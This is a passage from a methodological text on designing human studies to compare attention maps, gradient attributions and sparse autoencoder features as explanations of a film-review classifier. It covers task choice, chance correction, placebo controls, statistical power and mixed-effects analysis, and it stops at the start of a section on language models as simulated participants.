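Rating more features from a single SAE therefore can't remove all the uncertainty in a human study. The confidence intervals in Kissane and colleagues' study account for the random choice of 30 features from one dictionary, but not for chance differences between trained dictionaries. Suppose three SAEs that differ only in their seeds have 60%, 75% and 90% interpretable features. Rating 1,000 features from the first would measure its 60% precisely, but would give a poor estimate of what the method usually achieves. It is better to divide the same number of ratings among several SAEs and report the spread between them. A result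 from only one SAE applies only to that dictionary.

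## Choosing what participants are asked to do

After preparing the maps and sampling the SAE features, the experimenter has to decide what participants will do with them. Participants could rate an explanation, answer a question about a new input, or use the explanation in their daily work. These tasks measure different kinds of understanding, and some don't fit all three methods.

### Real applications, simplified tasks and formal measures

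*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three kinds. An application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task. For a medical model, doctors would use the explanations to diagnose patients, and researchers would count the errors. A human-grounded evaluation keeps the core of such a task but simplifies it enough for people without special training. A functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people, such as the sparsity of an explanation or the removal tests for attention maps. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this last kind mainly when human studies have validated the measure, when a method is immature, or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

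A trial in the real setting is the best evidence that an explanation is useful there, but *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that NLP researchers rarely run one, because it takes a lot of time and has to be designed for one application. It would also rank the methods for that application only. For example, a moderator settling a dispute over a single film review needs the reasons for one output, and a gradient map may be enough. An auditor looking for a recurring fault in thousands of reviews needs general patterns, which SAE features are more likely to provide. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these needs local and global interpretability.

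Most comparisons therefore use simplified tasks, though these can give misleading results (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*).

### Five tasks

The table lists five simplified tasks, with questions that could go with the film review classifier.

| Task | Question to the participant | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
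| Rating | How clear is this explanation, from 1 to 5? | None |
| Choosing an input | Which of these two new sentences activates the feature? | The sentence with the higher activation |
| Pointing | Where in this new sentence is the feature active? | The position with the highest activation |
| Naming | What do these examples have in common? | None; researchers compare the description with the examples or with other people's descriptions |
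| Predicting the output | Will the classifier call this new sentence praise or criticism? | The classifier's answer, even if it is wrong |

Ratings measure plausibility. People can rate any display, so all three methods fit this task, but people can find a tidy picture clear without understanding the model, and a placebo explanation may look just as tidy. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a version in which people pick the better of two explanations. This avoids the problem that some people give higher ratings than others, but the task still has no correct answer.

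Narrower questions make ratings easier to interpret. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), crowd workers saw three passages and a summary for each concept. They rated separately whether the highlighted parts had a consistent meaning and whether the concept was related to the task. The first question suits an SAE feature but makes little sense for a single gradient map, which covers only one passage.

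Asking participants to choose an input tests whether they can tell what activates a learned feature. After seeing examples of negated praise, they might have to choose between "hardly a triumph" and "a cast of newcomers". An SAE feature has a measurable activation for both, so there is a correct answer. An attention map or gradient attribution for "The film was not good" gives no such measurement for other sentences. Participants can choose correctly by ruling out the wrong input, without knowing why the right one fits.

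In a pointing task, participants mark where a feature is active. The task suits SAE features best, but it could also be used for an attention head if participants saw the head's maps for several sentences and then pointed to the word that would receive the most weight in a new one. Gradient maps could be used the same way. The experimenter has to hide the map for the test sentence, because otherwise participants could just read off the brightest word. Even with the map hidden, they may score well by clicking on whatever stands out, such as the only emotional word in a sentence or the animal in the middle of a photograph.

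A naming task measures whether people can put a pattern into words. It works for SAE features, and for attention heads if participants see maps from many sentences. They might name one head "links negations to the words they negate". A gradient attribution explains one output for one input, so it has no recurring part to name. A participant can get partial credit with a vague answer, such as "bird" for a feature that responds only to beaks. Naming also misses patterns that people recognise but can't describe. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) regard a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the inputs that activate it from those that don't, even if no short description exists.

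Pointing and naming tasks favour SAEs in a comparison of the three methods. Predicting the classifier's output is a more natural task to use for all three, because the classifier gives an answer for every sentence whichever method explains it. All participants can predict the same answers, and the experimenter can score them the same way.

### Making output prediction fair

People can often predict a model's output by doing the model's job themselves. If the film classifier is right about 90% of reviews, a participant who ignores the explanation and judges every review correctly will predict 90% of its answers. If the classifier is wrong about half of the reviews in the test set, the same strategy will predict 50%. Participants can also succeed by noticing an unintended clue in the explanation, such as the highlighted punctuation that reveals the classifier's mistakes.

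*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) prevents this leak by removing the explanations before the test. Participants first see images with the model's answers and attribution maps, but without the true labels. They then predict the model's answers for new images without any maps, so they have to apply whatever rules they have learned. Another group goes through the same training without maps. A method's utility is the test accuracy of the group trained with maps divided by that of the group trained without them.

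In one study, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. By the third session, participants who had trained without maps correctly predicted 62.9% of the model's answers. Those who had trained with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that highlights coarse regions of an image, predicted 84.1%, which is 1.34 times as many. On a set of ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, the overall ratio was not above 1 for any of the six attribution methods. The maps may not have shown a rule that people could learn, or they may have shown one that people missed. The task can't separate these explanations, because it measures the map and the reader together.

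To predict outputs from attention maps or gradient attributions, participants have to see enough maps, each with the model's answer, to form a rule, because they can't tell from a single map what the model will do with another sentence. For example, if "not" before a word of praise is repeatedly bright in the colour for criticism on gradient maps, participants can predict that the model will classify "The ending was not convincing" as criticism. They rely more on the printed answers with attention maps, because attention weights alone don't show whether a word pushes the model towards praise or criticism.

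The examples for an SAE feature come from many inputs, but they don't show how the feature affects the output. A participant who recognises negated praise in a new sentence can guess that the classifier will label it as criticism, but only from their own knowledge of film reviews. For a feature that is active on cast lists, they would have no basis for a guess.

The experimenter can estimate how an entry affects the score by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the score along its direction, as Šula did. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is −0.6, the entry contributes about −1.2, and the card can state that the entry pushes this sentence towards criticism. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, calculate the importance of image features this way, training a linear classifier on top of each frozen image model and applying gradient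 × input to the SAE entries. The product is exact for a linear classifier, but it covers only what the SAE reconstructs, which in their models was between 71% and 90% of the variance. For a nonlinear classifier, switching the entry off and measuring the change in the output would be a more direct test.

With this link, a good result reflects the SAE and the gradient together. The amount of information participants see also has to be comparable across methods. Participants who see 20 passages for each of five SAE features have read far more text than those who see five gradient maps, and might do better for that reason alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues object to simplifying complex explanations for a trial, because complexity is a real property of a method. But nobody can read a card for each of the thousands of features in an SAE's dictionary, so a trial of SAEs also tests the rule that picks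 a handful of them.

### Forced choices between two inputs

Much of the human evidence on learned features comes from asking participants to choose an input. This kind of task is standard in psychophysics, which studies perception through many controlled choices with known answers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test an image classifier's own channels, not SAE entries. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that barely activated it. They chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly.

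The study compared ordinary photographs with synthetic reference images optimised to activate the channel as much as possible. Ten experts chose correctly on 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, where guessing would be expected to give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, non-experts did about as well as experts. Accuracy was not significantly higher for channels the researchers had hand-picked for looking interpretable.

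Participants also rated how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three channels, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely between people and were neutral on average, even though such images had clearly helped participants choose. An experimenter who had collected only ratings might have concluded that the images were of little use.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a much larger scale and also made it harder. They tested 767 units from nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, scores for all nine models were around 80%.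 Scores did not improve with larger models or larger training sets.

For two of the models, they then kept the same references but took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and came close to 50% with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest in the original task didn't necessarily remain easy in the harder one. The original scores of around 80% therefore measure whether people can recognise a unit's most extreme inputs, and a ranking of units may change with the difficulty of the trials.

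For SAEs trained on text, Paulo and Belrose used a version with five passages. Four activate the feature and one, the intruder, does not, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which may be high or low. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the top of the range. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

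These results come from two researchers who knew the method well, and outsiders might do worse. The passages may also have contained a visual clue. The highlighted words in the activating passages were those where the feature was active, but the highlights in the intruder were random. If the feature is active on phrases, highlights scattered over unrelated words could look wrong even to someone who doesn't know what the feature stands for.

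*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test in which participants read a description of a feature instead of examples. They then chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar one that didn't activate it. With the best method of writing descriptions, three annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, or 87%. Using similar texts makes it harder to succeed by recognising the general topic. But the score depends on the description as well as the feature, so a low score could mean that an interpretable feature had a bad description.

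### Pointing and naming in six vision transformers

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues wanted tasks in which participants couldn't find the answer by elimination. They compared SAE features from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The last four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then reused for many purposes.

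To choose comparable features, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they kept the three SAE features that contributed most to the prediction of the linear classifier on top of the model, excluding features active on more than 10% of image patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model. The trials covered only 545 to 1,305 different features, depending on the model, because the same feature could be important for several photographs.

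Participants saw a synthetic image that activated the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and a heat map for each photograph. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. In the naming task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks and finished in a normal time. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre) reports 228 participants in the pointing task, or about 40 per model.

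The score for a click depends on a heat map of the new photograph. RISE, the method that produced it, hides random parts of the image and records how the feature's activation changes. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value no higher than the map's mean. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

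A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. If 80% of the pixels are below the mean, a click on a pixel at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875, and a click on one at the 40th scores 0.25.

They scored the descriptions with another copy of CLIP, which can compare texts with images. The plausibility score is the average similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Using only those parts helps distinguish precise descriptions from vague ones. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against whole photographs, but 0.261 and 0.290 against the cropped parts. The agreement score measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

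| Model | Pointing (%) | Plausibility of names | Agreement on names | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the labelled model of the same size, on all three performance measures. The pointing and naming scores ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.84 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement). This is some evidence that both scores measure a common property, although six models are very few for a correlation.

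Confidence did not follow the other measures. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which was last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. The differences in confidence were small, at most 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and participants rated their confidence only in the naming task. Borowski and colleagues had found that confidence and accuracy were both higher for photographs than for synthetic images, so the two can agree, but an experimenter can't assume that they will.

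Part of the ranking depends on how the heat maps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with HSIC, a different attribution method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S, the other labelled model, fell to 69.2%, below DINOv3 and CLIP at about 72%. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order is the same, which is true of ViT-B's first place but not of ViT-S's position. The naming scores also depend partly on the program used to compare texts and images. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models with six other programs, but with one of them, BLIP, CLIP's features dropped from the best of the four to third.

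The choice of SAE had less effect. When the researchers trained a second SAE for each model and kept only features that appeared in both, the pointing scores changed by at most 3.3 points. The choice of photographs might matter more, since features that help distinguish ImageNet categories may favour models that learned from category labels.

The models' classification accuracy did not predict their pointing scores (a correlation of −0.48, far from significant with six models). Models whose features were confined to small areas scored much higher (a correlation of 0.91). Colin and colleagues suggest that such features give people a concrete place to look. But they used RISE heat maps both to measure how confined a feature was and to score the clicks, so the two measures aren't independent.

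The scoring rule also doesn't fix chance at 0.5, as an earlier version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* claimed for random clicks. A share $p_\mu$ of random clicks lands below the mean and scores 0.25 on average, while the rest score 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore

$$0.25\,p_\mu+0.75\,(1-p_\mu)=0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$$

Random clicks average 0.5 only if half of the pixels are below the mean. In a map with a small bright spot, the spot pulls the mean above most other pixels. If the share of pixels below the mean, $p_\mu$, is 0.8, random clicks average 0.35. Random clicking would score lower for models with features confined to small areas, which probably worked against ViT-B, so it can't explain ViT-B's lead. However, people don't click at random, and those who always clicked on the main object might score above 0.5 without understanding any feature. Colin and colleagues report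 no trials with uninformative explanations, which would show how far above 0.5 this could take them.

### Correcting for chance

The older forced-choice task did have such a control. Borowski and colleagues had found that people without any reference images scored close to 50%, and Zimmermann and colleagues took 50% as chance. But three of Borowski's participants had stressed how much the weakly activating references helped them. If all of those references show corn and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without any idea of what activates the unit. Removing all the references also removes this clue, so the control couldn't reveal its effect.

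Colin and colleagues kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, the 25,000th of 50,000. These should contain almost no information about what activates the unit. For ResNet-50, 62 participants were still correct on 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were correct on 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). These intervals are probably too narrow because the test used to calculate them treats each person's 40 answers as independent.

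In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The table shows these scores after different corrections, where $s$ is the score and $c$ is the measured chance level.

| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None, $s$ | 83% | 80% |
| Subtraction, $s-c$ | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Share of the room above chance, $(s-c)/(1-c)$ | 57.5% | 56.9% |
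| Ratio, $s/c$ | 1.38 | 1.49 |

Colin and colleagues subtract the chance level from each model's score and conclude that the ranking reverses. They report that ViT-B/32 scores 27 points above chance, which fits the rounded chance level of 53% in the earlier version of their paper. With that figure, ViT-B/32 achieves 57.4% of the possible improvement over chance, against 57.5% for ResNet-50. Either way, correcting for the possible improvement leaves the two models practically tied. Even if the original scores were exact, using the ends of the confidence intervals for chance gives a range of 55.3% to 59.4% for ResNet-50 and 54.6% to 58.9% for ViT-B/32.

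A simple model of the participants shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose they understand the unit on a share $k$ of the trials and answer those correctly, and on the rest they succeed at the chance level $c$. Then

$$s=k+(1-k)\,c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-c}{1-c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s-c=k\,(1-c)$$

Under this model, the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain is the share of trials on which people understood the unit. Subtracting chance from accuracy gives a smaller number when chance is higher, even if understanding is the same, because a perfect score is only 40 points above chance for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32. With $k=0.575$ for both networks, subtraction would give 23.0 points for ResNet-50 and 26.7 for ViT-B/32, so nearly all of the apparent reversal could arise without any difference in understanding.

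The model of the participants could be wrong, though. People may combine a vague idea of the unit with elimination, so no trial is purely understanding or purely chance. Subtraction does not need this model when it is used to measure how many more correct answers per hundred trials the strongly activating images produce. The ratio measures that gain relative to how well people do without those images, so the same gain looks bigger when the starting point is low. The utility score of Colin, Fel and colleagues is a ratio of this kind, with a group that trained without explanations in place of the control.

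The differences grow when tasks have different numbers of options. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, 65% accuracy is 45 points above the 20% expected from guessing, almost twice the 23 points for ResNet-50. But it is 56% of the possible gain over chance, slightly less than ResNet-50's 57.5%. Neither number shows that SAE features in text are easier or harder to understand than units in an image model, because the passages, participants and difficulty all differ.

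An experimenter who has seen the scores can choose a formula that puts either model first or produces a tie. The experimenter therefore has to fix the formula, and the control that will measure chance, before collecting data. In a trial of attention maps, gradient attributions and SAE features, each method needs its own measured chance level, since its display may offer clues that the others lack. Publishing the raw scores and chance levels lets readers check whether the ranking holds under a different correction.

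## Controls, sample size and a worked comparison

A trial to find which of the three methods best helps people predict the film review classifier's answers needs seven groups of participants. Three groups each see explanations from one method, three each see placebo explanations that resemble one method's, and one sees no explanation. The last four groups are needed because a group can do well for reasons unrelated to the model, such as having more to read.

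### One classifier, seven groups

All seven groups work with the same classifier and the same sentences. A computer randomly assigns each participant to only one group, because someone who had learned a rule from gradient maps would still know it when shown the SAE cards.

In the training phase, participants study 16 sentences with the classifier's answers, and every group except the no-explanation group also sees an explanation for each. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study of output prediction in which Hase and Bansal also used 16 examples. Participants then predict the classifier's answers for 20 new sentences without explanations, as in the tests that *ConSim* (2025) describes.

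The attention group sees raw attention weights from heads that the experimenter chose by a fixed rule. The gradient group sees integrated gradients for the difference between the praise and criticism scores, with a blank sentence as the baseline. The SAE group sees cards for the three entries that contribute most to this difference, and each card states which way the entry pushes the score. Every group sees each training sentence for 45 seconds, because without a limit the SAE group might study each sentence for several times as long as the others. Nobody can study three cards thoroughly in 45 seconds, so the result applies only to this time limit.

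The 20 test sentences are five that the classifier correctly labels as praise, five that it wrongly labels as praise, and the same numbers for criticism. Participants who always answer "praise", or who give their own judgement of each sentence instead of predicting the classifier's label, will score about 50%. The training sentences need the same mixture, or participants will expect the classifier to be right more often than it is in the test. Since real classifiers are wrong much less often, the experimenter should report scores separately for the sentences the classifier labels correctly and those it labels wrongly.

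The experimenter should tell participants about the placebos only at the end, and all groups should read the same neutral description of the display. The analyst should see the groups labelled only by letter until the analysis code is final.

Attention checks must be equally easy in every group. Asking which answer the classifier gave to the previous sentence is fair, but asking what a bright word means would exclude people who found the display hard to understand. The experimenter should preregister the exclusion rules by publishing them before collecting data. Even fair rules can't prevent unequal dropout. If 50 people in the SAE group average 70% and another ten who would have averaged 55% drop out, the group's score is 70% instead of 67.5%. The experimenter should count the dropouts in each group and check whether reasonable guesses about their scores would change the ranking of the methods.

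### What a placebo can do by itself

The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason to go first.

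Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a mock nutrition app. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the algorithm needed their details because the details were necessary for the algorithm. On nearly every question about trust, the median answer was higher in both explanation groups than in the group without explanations. When the app recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad, four people in each explanation group chose it, and nobody in the other group did. The groups were too small for significance tests, and all the participants had a background in IT.

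Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found the same effect with heat maps in a larger study. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. They followed its verdict 78.7% of the time when they also saw a heat map of the most important words. When the map highlighted random words instead, they followed it 73.4% of the time, still significantly more often than with the verdict alone. The real map therefore had some effect of its own, but without the random map, researchers would have credited it with the whole increase.

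A placebo explanation can also satisfy people without teaching them anything. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US retirement benefits in various scenarios. After each practice scenario, an AI agent gave one group a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got a placebo, which said only that claiming at 70 would pay the most in the long run, and a third got no explanation. In a later test without explanations, the average error was 2.52 years for the first group, 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the third. The difference between the first two groups was significant, but they were equally satisfied with the agent.

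In this study, people who read placebos were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who read nothing. Satisfaction was higher among those who made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39 with error), perhaps because participants gave their ratings after the test and already knew how they had done. Participants in the film review trial should therefore rate the explanations before they take the test.

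### A placebo for each method

An experimenter can turn an attention map or gradient attribution into a placebo by shuffling the scores among the words. Shymanski and colleagues would object, because they distinguish placebos from random or misleading explanations, which they consider generally unsuitable as a baseline. Their own placebos add no information, whereas a shuffled map may mark "film" in the colour for criticism and teach a false rule. The placebo group would then do worse, which would make the real map look better. But a heat map that added no information would have to be one uniform colour, and nobody would mistake it for a gradient map. Shuffling is an acceptable compromise if the trial includes a no-explanation group, since a placebo group that scores below that group has probably been misled.

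The placebo also has to look about as sensible as the real explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A map with "the" as its brightest word could have the same effect. Shuffling scores only among words of the same type, such as nouns with nouns, reduces this risk, but the placebo then still contains some real information about which types of words matter.

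For the SAE, the placebo cards can come from an SAE trained on a copy of the classifier with random weights, though other baselines are possible. The experimenter should select the placebo cards by the same rule as the real cards and give them the same layout.

### How many participants

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two groups with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

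$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent trials. Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. For accuracies of 60% and 70%, the expression in square brackets is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and $n$ is 354. Comparing three methods with each other takes three tests, which gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result. Dividing the 5% among them raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.394 and $n$ to 472.

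Twenty answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how similar answers from the same person are, on a scale where 0 means no more alike than answers from different people. With $m$ trials per person, the number of trials has to increase by the design effect

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 20 trials per participant and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The study needs about 920 predictions per group, or 47 participants. Doubling the test to 40 trials would only reduce this to 35 participants per group, because each extra answer from the same person adds less information. If the correlation were 0.10, the 20-trial test would need 69 participants per group. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should check it.

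*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) shows that such planning is feasible. Participants guessed ages from photographs with the help of a model. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 546 guesses per condition to detect a difference of one year, and they collected about 828, or ten per participant. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05, these would be worth about 571 independent guesses, which is still enough.

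Most studies are smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined studies from a 2019 language technology conference in which people rated model outputs. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations based on larger datasets, this design usually could not detect a difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

### Invented results

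Suppose the experimenter rounds up to 50 participants per group, or 350 in all, and collects 1,000 predictions from each group. The results below are invented. The no-explanation group was right 60% of the time.

| Method | Real explanation | Placebo | Gain over placebo | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 61% | 61% | 0 points | −6.0 to 6.0 |
| Gradient | 66% | 62% | 4 points | −1.9 to 9.9 |
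| SAE | 70% | 68% | 2 points | −3.7 to 7.7 |

The SAE has the highest raw accuracy, four points above gradient attribution. Gradient attribution has the largest gain over placebo, at four points compared with two for the SAE. It also ranks first under the other corrections for chance, which use a ratio or a share of the possible improvement.

The SAE group scored ten points higher than the no-explanation group, and the placebo group scored eight points higher. SAE entries from a random network often respond to single words, so a placebo card might show only sentences with "not". This card contains no information about what the classifier has learned, but it may lead participants to notice how the classifier answered the training sentences with "not" in them. The SAE group's 70% is the relevant number if the goal is only to help people predict the classifier, whatever the source of the help,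 but the two-point gain over the placebo group is the better measure of whether the SAE's account of the classifier helped.

This gain depends heavily on the placebo. If the experimenter had instead shuffled the real cards among the training sentences, and that placebo had scored 62%, the SAE's gain would be eight points and it would rank first again. The three placebos also remove different things. A shuffled gradient map breaks the link between words and scores, while the SAE placebo keeps any theme that comes from the text alone. Ranking the methods by gain over placebo is therefore fair only if their placebos are equally strict, which no calculation can guarantee.

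The trial is also far too small to confirm the new ranking. The difference between the gains involves four groups, each with its own random error, and it is only two points. The required number of independent trials per group is

$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.2244+0.2356+0.2100+0.2176)}{0.02^2}\approx 17{,}400$$

The four numbers in the second bracket are $p(1-p)$ for 66%, 62%, 70% and 68%. The result is about 49 times the 354 trials from the first calculation, because the difference is a fifth as large, which multiplies the number of trials by 25, and the random error of four groups nearly doubles it. The design effect raises the number to about 34,000 predictions per group, which would take roughly 1,700 participants per group.

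With 1,000 predictions per group, the 95% interval for the two-point difference runs from −6.2 to 10.2. If the true difference were two points, the trial would produce a significant result only about 8% of the time, and about one in ten of these results would wrongly favour the SAE. To be significant, a difference would have to exceed eight points, four times the true value. Card and colleagues warn of both problems and advise experimenters to consider carefully whether an underpowered comparison is worth running.

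In the trial, people who trained with SAE cards predicted the classifier better than those who trained with attention maps, by nine points (interval 1.9 to 16.1, corrected for three tests). The other two differences between the methods' raw scores are not significant after this correction, but that doesn't show that those methods are equally good. To claim that, the experimenter would have to define a negligible difference in advance, such as three points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it.

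### Treating people and sentences as samples

The intervals in the table allow for differences between people but not between sentences. The sentences are also a sample, because the aim is to measure how well people predict the classifier on reviews in general, not just on these 20. Wolsiefer explains that when an analysis ignores this variation, its results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same items.

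Suppose the advantage of gradient maps over SAE cards varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone sees the same 20 test sentences, the choice of sentences alone gives the average advantage a standard error of 15/√20 = 3.4 points, even with a million participants. With 200 sentences, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) note in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, citing work by Westfall and colleagues, that a design with too few items may lack power even with an infinite number of participants.

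The training sentences matter at least as much, because participants see explanations only for these sentences. If everyone trains on the same 16 sentences, the trial tests only 16 explanations per method. The 50 participants in each group should therefore get 50 different selections from a large pool of sentences, and every group should use the same 50 selections. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) similarly divided its tweets into ten separate sets and gave each participant one at random.

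A mixed-effects model can then account for both kinds of variation in one analysis. For this trial, it could be

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{group}}+u_{\text{person}}+w_{\text{sentence}}+v_{\text{sentence, group}}$$

where $P$ is the probability of a correct prediction. The logarithm of the odds replaces $P$ itself so that the model can't predict a probability below 0 or above 1. The $\beta$ terms are fixed effects, the averages the experimenter wants to know. The other three are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a larger population. $u$ is higher for people who are good at the task, $w$ is higher for easy sentences, and $v$ allows a sentence to be easier with one method than with another. The experimenter can add a term for each selection of training sentences in the same way.

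In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a model of this type for 2,730 judgements about energy forecasts. They treated the forecasts as a sample but entered the judges, two language models, as fixed effects. Their results are therefore evidence about other forecasts but not about other judges.

Some researchers run one analysis on each person's average and another on each sentence's average, and accept a result if both are significant. According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this does not keep false positives at the stated rate. Mixed-effects models also have problems with small samples. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites a simulation in which even a simple logistic model needed at least 50 clusters with 50 observations each. In the film trial, each person contributes only 20 answers. No practical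 formula exists for the power of such models, so Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulation, in which the experimenter generates thousands of artificial datasets with the expected differences, analyses each one, and counts how often the result is significant.

The model estimates differences in log-odds, which can rank gains differently from percentage points. An increase from 50% to 54% is larger in points than one from 90% to 93%, but smaller in log-odds (0.16 against 0.39). The preregistration should state which scale decides the ranking.

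### What to disclose

Card and colleagues found that 34% of the experiments they examined didn't report the number of ratings per item, and 28% didn't report the number of raters. Readers need both figures to judge how precise a result is. A report of the film trial should give the number of people, sentences and predictions in each group, as well as how many people were excluded or lost and why. It should also include the power calculation made before the trial, with all its assumptions. Power calculated afterwards from the observed difference can't replace this. The report should also compare the assumed intraclass correlation with the one found in the data.

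The report should also give readers enough detail to rebuild the explanations. For attention, they need the layers, the heads and the rule for choosing them. For gradients, they need the output, the baseline and the colour scale. For the SAE, they need the dictionary's size, sparsity and random seed, and the rule for selecting cards. The report should describe how the experimenter made each placebo and print several next to the real explanations, because readers need to see what the placebos left out to interpret the gains.

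The results should include the raw accuracy of each of the seven groups, separately for sentences the classifier got right and wrong, with intervals for the differences between groups. The report should identify the preregistered main comparison and list every departure from the plan. It should also include the anonymous answers from each trial.

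## Using language models in place of human participants

The seven-group trial with 350 invented participants was still too small to rank the methods by their gain over placebo. Language models can do the same tasks for almost nothing. *ConSim* collected nearly half a million predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for about seven dollars. Researchers have a model either read a description of a learned feature and predict where the feature is active, or study explanations of a classifier and predict its answers. The results of either task are evidence about human understanding only if people given the same materials would rank the methods in the same order.

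### Predicting where a feature is active

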